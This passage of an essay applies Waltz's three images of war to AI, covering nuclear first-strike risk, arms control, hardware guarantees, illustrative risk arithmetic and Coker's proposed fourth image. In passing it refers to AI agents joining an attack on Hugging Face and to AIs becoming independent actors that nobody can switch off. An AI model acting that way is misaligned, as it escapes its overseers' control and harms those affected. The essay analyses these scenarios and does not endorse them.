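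Arms control is another remedy. Zwetsloot and Dafoe mention the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences, partly to keep each other's deterrents credible. A modern version might limit tracking satellites or space-based interceptors. Pimpale doubts that a leading country would sign, arguing that only its rival would benefit. But limits would also make the leader safer, because in the one-sided version of the illustration, its advantage made the weaker state more willing to strike first. That may not persuade a government that expects its lead to last.

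### Whether this is structure in Waltz's sense

Zwetsloot and Dafoe call the first-strike danger structural, but Waltz probably would not have. In *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), he wrote that big changes in transport, communications and warfare strongly affect how states deal with one another, but happen at the level of the units. He considered nuclear weapons the greatest of these changes, but states still had to look after themselves, so the structure had not changed. This was awkward for his theory, because he credited nuclear weapons with much of the long peace after 1945, and they were not part of the structure that was supposed to explain so much.

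Other theorists have tried to account better for technology. In *The Logic of Anarchy* (1993), Barry Buzan, Charles Jones and Richard Little added "interaction capacity", meaning how far and how easily states can move goods, people, armies and information. They put it at the level of the system but outside its structure. In *Process Variables in Neorealist Theory* (1996), Glenn Snyder described "structural modifiers", such as military technology, which affect every state and change how anarchy and the distribution of power work in practice. Daniel Deudney's *Bounding Power* (2007) gives technology a larger role. He argues that geography and technology determine how much violence people can do to one another, and that once they can do enough harm, anarchy is no longer compatible with security.

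These theories are easier to apply to AI if we separate three claims: that AI shifts the distribution of capabilities, that it changes how quickly and visibly states interact, and that an AI able to enforce agreements would end anarchy among states.

#### A shift in the distribution of capabilities

Waltz could accept this claim without changing his theory. He thought a state with a secure second-strike capability gained little from having more weapons than its rivals. If AI allowed one country to find nearly all of its rivals' launchers, superior force would matter again, and there might in effect be one great power instead of two or three. That would be a change of structure by his definition. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, includes differing views on whether AGI would alter the nuclear balance this deeply or would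 mainly give more actors destructive capabilities.

In the first version of the illustration, both states acquired the same AI, so the distribution of capabilities did not change, and there was still no authority above them. Yet the level of suspicion at which each would strike fell from 95% to 40%. This change matters most in a crisis, but it falls outside Waltz's definition of structure. It is covered by Snyder's modifiers, which include technology that makes attack more attractive to everyone.

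A tracking system could also move from one category to the other. It would start as one country's advantage and, once every major power had it, become part of the conditions they all live under, as the railways were in 1914. Nuclear weapons made only part of this shift because most states never acquired them. The software can spread more easily than warheads, but the satellites and submarines needed to use it would not.

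#### Faster and more visible interaction

Speed fits well with the idea of interaction capacity. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI race would speed up the automation of warfare and leave less time for decisions in a crisis. It suggests that weaker nuclear states losing ground might be tempted to automate the decision to launch. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) describes the case for doing so. Hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles already leave less time to respond, so an automatic system might deter an attacker who hoped to win before anyone could order retaliation. Critics of such systems reply that a machine might start the war it was meant to prevent. But AI could also give a president more time to think by detecting an attack sooner, as Su and colleagues point out.

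AI could make launchers easier to detect, but advances in AI may be hard to detect. Winter-Levy contrasts a network of ocean sensors, which rivals would see being built, with software that makes better use of data a country already collects. The sensors would alarm rivals but give them years to respond, whereas the software might give them no warning. Once governments knew that such a software breakthrough was possible, they could never be certain that it had not already happened.

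Better visibility can also help to keep the peace. A state that uses satellites to count missile trucks in their garages can check that its rival is keeping to a treaty or is not preparing to attack. But it can also use the same information for targeting. An agreement might prevent this by allowing occasional checks but not continuous tracking, since a truck's position yesterday is of little use to an attacker. The value of such an agreement would depend on whether AI could reconstruct a continuous track from occasional sightings.

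#### An AI that enforces agreements

To end anarchy, an AI would have to stop states from cheating on agreements or punish them afterwards, and no existing system is close to being able to do that to a nuclear power. Detecting cheating would not be enough, just as satellites did not end anarchy during the Cold War.

The closest practical proposal is more modest. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers using safeguards built into AI hardware to make promises between states more credible. States might guarantee that their AI projects would not significantly change the balance of power among them, or they might allow the balance to shift but guarantee that no project would undermine another country's nuclear deterrent. The second guarantee would be aimed directly at the first-strike problem.

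Hardware of this kind would leave anarchy in place, because nobody would be entitled to command the states that used it. It would make particular agreements harder to break, but only while states could not remove the safeguards or make their own unrestricted chips. The forbidden uses would also be hard to define, since software that recognises a missile truck may differ little from software that recognises an ordinary lorry. Deudney uses the term "negarchy" for arrangements in which members restrain one another without obeying a ruler. Reliable hardware guarantees would be closer to negarchy than to a world government.

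An AI that could punish any state, including a nuclear power, would have to withstand or prevent nuclear retaliation. It would therefore need the ability to disarm a state, which Winter-Levy and Lalwani think is very hard to obtain. A government that controlled such an AI would in effect rule the others. If no government controlled it, states would have to trust its judgement without being able to overrule it. Either arrangement would replace anarchy with hierarchy, which is the deepest change that Waltz's theory allows.

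Such an enforcer would not necessarily bring peace. Civil wars break out within states, which are already supposed to have a central authority. Waltz warned in 1979 that the prospect of a world government would lead states to prepare for a world civil war, because each would want to control the government or at least keep it out of hostile hands. States that expected an AI to bind them permanently would have the same reason to fight over who designed it, and they would have to fight before it was switched on.

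## How the predictions change with the level chosen

People who fully agree on how AI affects submarines and missile trucks can still disagree about whether the danger is structural. The other five cases are also open to interpretation. The table gives one reading of each case, with the AI's role and the main cause in separate columns.

| Case | What the AI was | Image that explains most | What that image leaves out | Remedy that follows |
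|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated nuclear crises | An individual in the post of head of government | First | The same model behaved differently under a deadline | Test models in many situations, then retrain or replace them |
| Governments that use AI in decisions on war | An adviser, or an automatic defence | Second | A fast rival can rush even a well-run government | Rules on who checks the advice and who can insist on delay |
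| Attack on Hugging Face | Many individual agents, run by one company | Second | The agents' readiness to join in, and perhaps competition between developers | Better security and oversight at the company, and liability |
| RAND's exercise | One suspect among several, then an attacker with no known motives | Third, for the danger of war between the United States and China | Why the agents attacked | Measures that help whoever is guilty, better attribution, a channel between governments |
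| Goldstein's model | A unit that can bargain and fight | Third | Whether a swarm of AIs could keep a promise | Limits on how fast AI gains power, and legal rights for AIs |
| Nuclear deterrence | An obedient tool of one or both states | Third, if it is broad enough to include technology | How much damage leaders would accept | Weapons that survive a first strike, and limits on tracking |

The role an AI plays in a conflict doesn't determine which of Waltz's images best explains it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face acted as individuals, but OpenAI's procedures probably explain more than the agents' characters do. This is also the least certain of the classifications. If training records showed that a particular change had made the model so ready to join an attack, the first image would explain more.

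The remedies differ in who can carry them out. A developer can retrain a model, and a ministry can change its own rules, without anyone else's consent. A limit on tracking satellites would need at least two rival governments to agree, although a state can act alone to hide its weapons better. Officials therefore have a practical reason to prefer explanations from the first two images, whether or not those explanations are correct.

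### Three questions for placing an AI

It makes sense to treat the AI as an individual decision-maker if another model in the same position would have acted differently. Investigators can sometimes check this after a real incident by giving a second model the recorded inputs. The replay is reliable only up to the first choice on which the two models differ, because after that the opponent would have responded differently.

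The comparison can also miss a fault that every available model shares, such as the models' failure to mention accidents in Payne's tournament. Testers should therefore include a model trained to behave differently, or a human officer, among the replacements.

Whether an AI is a unit depends on whether it holds resources and pursues aims that others must bargain over. Nobody had to bargain with the agents at Hugging Face, because OpenAI could switch them off. An AI that nobody could switch off would still need some way to accept an offer and keep to it.

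A danger is structural in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense, though not necessarily in Waltz's narrower one, if it would remain even when every AI did exactly what its owner wanted and every owner preferred peace. The second condition is needed because an owner may want to start a war. An obedient AI would then be dangerous, but the cause would lie in the owner's aims.

An AI can meet more than one of these tests, as the two unmanned submarines in Erskine and Miller's example do. A different model might have avoided the clash, so the AI matters as an individual. The submarines have no property or goals that the governments would have to bargain over, so they are not units. But two submarines that followed orders perfectly could still fight if each government had given orders that it thought defensive and the other thought threatening. Both a better model and an agreement to keep such vessels apart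 would reduce the danger.

### One scenario at three levels

Suppose two rival states let AI systems handle five crises a year between them. All the figures here are invented for illustration and are far higher than the real rate of war between states.

We can first treat the AI as an individual. If there are five crises a year and each has a 10% chance of escalating, the chance that none escalates is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 0.59, so the yearly risk is 41%. If both states switch to a model that cuts the chance per crisis to 1%, the yearly risk falls to 5%. Changing only the model therefore reduces the risk a lot, but the chance of at least one escalation over ten years would still be about 40%.

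The calculation assumes that both states adopt the better model. If just one does, the yearly risk falls only to about 25%, because its rival's AI can still escalate a crisis. This figure assumes that either side's AI can escalate a crisis on its own and that the two were equally likely to do so before the change.

It also assumes that the crises are independent, so that escalation in one doesn't change the chance of escalation in another. This could easily be wrong when the same model handles all five. The model might have a flaw that appears only under certain conditions, which last a whole year and occur in one year out of ten. If every crisis escalates in that year and none does in the other nine, the average is still 10% per crisis, but the yearly chance of any escalation is 10% instead of 41%. All five crises escalate in the bad year, though, which would happen only once in 100,000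 years if they were independent. Testers who had seen the model only in good conditions would also think it was safe.

Independence could also fail if restraint leads to further challenges, as GPT-5.2's restraint did in Payne's open-ended games. Suppose the new model has a 1% chance of escalating in the first crisis, but each time it backs down, its government comes under more pressure to stand firm and the chance doubles. By the fifth crisis the chance is 16%, and the risk over the year is 28%. The rival might also provoke more crises. But if the chance stayed at 1% per crisis, it would take about 52 crises a year to bring the yearly risk back to 41%, so a calmer model would usually still be worth having.

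If the AI is instead treated as a unit, it becomes a third party alongside the two states, and the number of pairs that can fight rises from one to three. If each pair has a 2% chance of war in a year, the yearly risk of at least one war rises from 2% to about 6%. Retraining the two states' own advisers would not change the AI's aims. The states would have to deter it, bargain with it or stop it from becoming independent.

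This version assumes that the newcomer leaves relations between the two states unchanged. If fear of the AI removed any chance of war between them, the total risk would still be about 4%, twice what it was before. If they competed to enlist the AI and the risk of war between them rose to 5%, the total would be about 9%. The wars might not be independent either. If any one war always drew in everybody, the yearly risk would stay at 2%, but every war would be a general war. If the pairs were independent, all three pairs would fight in the same year only about once in 125,000 years.

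Counting pairs also becomes misleading as the number of parties grows. Two states and ten independent AIs form 66 pairs, and at 2% per pair the combined yearly risk would be 74%. But most of those pairs would probably have nothing to fight over, and the 2% figure makes sense only for parties that already have a serious dispute. At the actual rate for states, the combined yearly risk for 66 pairs would be about 0.5%.

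In the last version, the AI is part of the structure. Both systems obey perfectly and escalate only on a government's order. In one crisis out of ten, one of the governments gives that order because it fears that its rival is about to strike. The yearly risk is 41%, the same as with the worse model in the first version, but retraining will not lower it because the AI's obedience does not make either government less afraid. The AI could make both more afraid if it also helped each to find the other's weapons.

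Real cases would probably be mixed. Suppose that of every 100 crises, four escalate because an AI departs from its orders and six because a frightened government orders escalation. Perfect obedience would then cut the yearly risk from 41% to 27%, while removing the governments' fear would cut it to 18%. This assumes that neither remedy affects the other cause. If trusting both sides' AIs to obey made governments less afraid, and they ordered escalation half as often, obedience alone would cut the risk to 14%. But a government that trusted its AI completely might take more risks with it.

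The same AI will not frighten every government equally. Sajduk (2019), in *Theoretical Premises of the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on International Relations*, cites the political scientist Alexander Wendt's remark that 500 British nuclear weapons threaten the United States less than five North Korean ones do. If Wendt is right, better relations between two states could lower the risk of conflict even if the technology stayed the same. Waltz's structure leaves this effect out because it includes how much power states have but not whether they are friends.

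The three versions do not show which level matters most, because they start from different numbers. A 2% yearly risk, for example, is only a 0.4% chance in each of five crises. The versions do, however, predict different results if both governments replaced their models. Someone who blamed the AI's dispositions would expect far fewer escalations, while someone who blamed the governments' fear would expect no change. It would take 29 peaceful crises in a row, or nearly six years' worth, before chance became an unlikely explanation (below 5%) for the improvement. Smaller incidents, such as alerts and troop movements, would provide an answer sooner if they had the same causes.

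### Coker's fourth image

All three versions place AI within Waltz's existing scheme. Coker (2018), in *Still 'the human thing'?*, asks whether we should instead see AI "as a Fourth Image", but he doesn't settle the question.

Coker's main complaint about the first image is that Waltz's picture of human nature had not changed since 1959, when people believed that only humans could play chess, fly a plane or compose music. He accepts that Waltz paid attention to technology, especially nuclear weapons. But Waltz still believed that people's fate depends largely on their relations with other people, and Coker thinks their relations with machines matter too.

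Coker takes his account of agency from the French sociologist Bruno Latour, whose actor-network theory treats both people and things as participants in the networks that bring about an outcome. On this view, anything that makes an action possible or prevents it has agency, even if it intends nothing. A person needs a hammer to drive in a nail, and a company needs bookkeeping to run. In Coker's military example, the armed forces monitor drone pilots' brain rhythms, heart rates and eye movements, and can transfer control from a pilot who seems too stressed, so the decision to fire depends on both the pilot and the equipment.

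In a hypothetical example, an AI adviser gives bad advice in 10% of crises and officials catch 80% of its mistakes, so they act on bad advice in 2% of crises. A new version gives bad advice in only 5%, but the officials have come to trust it and catch only 40% of its mistakes, so they act on bad advice in 3%. A test of the model alone would show an improvement, although the model and officials together do worse.

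Coker also draws on *Of Parts and Wholes*, a 2013 article in which Cudworth and Hobden argue that international relations has focused too narrowly on human beings. They point out that soldiers depend on binoculars, gun sights and amphetamines, and that armies have long used horses, dogs, pigeons and dolphins. Coker uses this argument to criticise Waltz for underestimating how tools extend what people can do and for overlooking what people gain from working with animals. Cudworth and Hobden say little about Waltz in the article and direct their complaint at the whole discipline. Coker's criticisms may still be fair, but they apply to most of Waltz's contemporaries too.

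Cudworth and Hobden also support Coker only in part, because they reject much of what he takes from Latour. They object that actor-network theory can't explain power because it treats all agency as the same kind. They instead distinguish three kinds. Reproductive agency keeps existing social relations going, transformative agency is a struggle to change who controls resources, and affective agency is a large collective effect, such as a pandemic's, on the conditions in which others act.

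These kinds of agency fit the possible roles of AI quite well. An AI adviser that repeated a ministry's habits would have reproductive agency, and an AI that fought for its own resources would have transformative agency. A technology that left every government less time to decide would have affective agency, even if it had no goals. If so, the term "AI" covers several kinds of cause, which is a reason not to give AI its own single image.

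In a later article, *Are we Posthuman yet?*, Cudworth and Hobden (2025) develop the point about responsibility. A gun makes a shooting possible, but that doesn't make the gun and the person who fires it equally responsible. They ask who would be liable if an autonomous drone killed someone: the drone, the programmer, the commander who launched it or the government that authorised the conflict. They think things affect the world only through the social relations in which people use them. An image that located the cause of a war in AI itself might make it easier for the people who built or deployed the system to avoid the question of liability.

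### The case for keeping three images

The usual reply to Coker is that AI needs no image of its own, because it can affect war through individuals, states and the system. Sajduk notes that Coker gives no clear answer, and argues that AI changes the capabilities of states, which in turn changes the balance of power. That is already part of Waltz's third image. Waltz wrote in 1979 that the lasting forces of politics influence nations more than new military technology does, but Sajduk considers this an exception. In his later work, Waltz treated military technology as crucial to what happens to states.

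Sajduk's argument goes partly beyond Waltz's theory. He also calls AI a "systemic technology", a term from the political scientist Geoffrey Herrera. Like railways and telecommunications, such a technology can't be treated as a feature of one state, because it changes how far and how fast all states can interact. Accounting for this requires broadening Waltz's third image, without adding a fourth.

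Coker's evidence also supports the reply. He suggests that technology has shaped all three of Waltz's images. No state could govern without writing and counting, and the telegraph, telephone and radio helped create a political system that covered the whole world. If technology has shaped all three, one would expect AI to do so too. Singer kept three levels because pressure groups affect world politics mainly through the state, and the same reasoning applies to AI advisers. It wouldn't apply to an AI that had become independent of every state, but the third image already covers such an AI as a new unit under anarchy.

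Even the combined failure of model and officials belongs to the second image, since a ministry decides how its staff check advice. Latour's view is useful because it implies that investigators should test the model and the officials together. Justifying a fourth image would require a conflict whose cause could not be found in the decision-makers, their organisations or the situation between them, and Coker doesn't offer an example.

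He is right, however, that the first image can no longer be only about people. He lists human weaknesses that a machine might lack, such as a desire for revenge, hatred of a racial group or loyalty to one's own side. But he also fears that machines will copy human behaviour and help people fight more effectively. Language models learn from human writing, so this fear seems more relevant now than when he wrote. He guesses that a superintelligent machine might lose interest in human quarrels and go on strike, which would leave no fourth image to study. Which of these happens would depend on an AI's dispositions, and the first image can include dispositions whether or not they are human.

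AI creates a more awkward problem by producing small systems inside larger ones. The message board was an anarchy from the perspective of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but from the US government's perspective the attack began inside a single firm. The simplest solution is to apply Waltz's scheme again on a smaller scale, with agents as the units and the message board as their system. This fits Cudworth and Hobden's description of systems that overlap and contain very different members.

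The same picture leads them to a more serious objection. They think a small action in a complex system can have a huge effect and a large one almost none, and that searching for an ultimate cause is not far from guesswork. If they are right, no column in a table can show which image explains most. In simulations, researchers can change the model and the situation separately and then together, as Touchent did with the last move of a war. This partly answers the objection, but explanations of real wars deserve less confidence.

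Cudworth and Hobden's doubts suggest a remedy that doesn't depend on finding the main cause. They recommend precaution and building resilience into systems. The "no-regret" measures that RAND's players wanted are similarly useful, because they limit the damage whether an attack begins with a faulty model, a careless company or a frightened government. But these measures won't prevent the next attack, and a government with a limited budget still has to decide which cause to work on.

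### Whether AI needs new frameworks

Coker's question is part of a wider discussion about whether theories of international relations can account for AI. Baele, Bukhari and colleagues (2024), in *AI IR*, describe the literature as thriving but fragmented. Payne, Watts and colleagues (2024), in *Analytical Frameworks and the Geopolitics of AI*, ask whether AI requires rethinking international relations or whether the excitement will fade. Burton, in *Theories of AI and the Necessity of Moving Between Disciplines*, counts the security dilemma among the existing ideas that can help explain AI. The first-strike problem between nuclear powers supports this view, since the security dilemma applies to it unchanged.

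Ingvild Bode's *AI Technologies and International Relations*, the fullest survey of this question, reviewed the field in 2024 and found four main subjects: the balance of power, governance, disinformation and ethics. Most of the work relies on established concepts. Scholars of military strategy in particular tend to treat technology either as a neutral tool or as a force that develops by its own logic, and see no pressing need for new concepts. Scholars of ethics are more inclined to ask whether the old ones still work.

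Bode also identifies three newer lines of research, one of which draws on science and technology studies and treats technology as shaped by people and politics. On this view, a designer who chooses the data for a weapon's targeting system also helps decide what counts as acceptable use of force. This is an important addition to the second image, because a company may make this choice long before any minister considers going to war.

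Other researchers argue that talk of an AI arms race draws attention to the great powers, hides opportunities for cooperation and may itself increase tension. Their argument resembles Singer's point that the international system matters partly through how leaders perceive it. If two governments race because they have been persuaded that they are in a race, a structural explanation is incomplete without an account of who persuaded them.

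The remaining line of research extends beyond the great powers to technology companies and the Global South. Governments invite companies to give expert advice on AI rules, and where no binding international rules exist, the companies' designs set standards in practice. Countries in the Global South may again be excluded from making the rules. The new actors in Bode's review are firms and countries, not AI systems, and Waltz's theory already includes both.

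Bode acknowledges that academic publishing rewards scholars for proposing new concepts, and suggests that a new concept should help people see something they could not see before. Latour's idea of agency does this when it leads someone to examine a model and its users together. A fourth image has not yet met this standard, because nobody has used one to predict a conflict or recommend a remedy that analysts using the other three would have missed.
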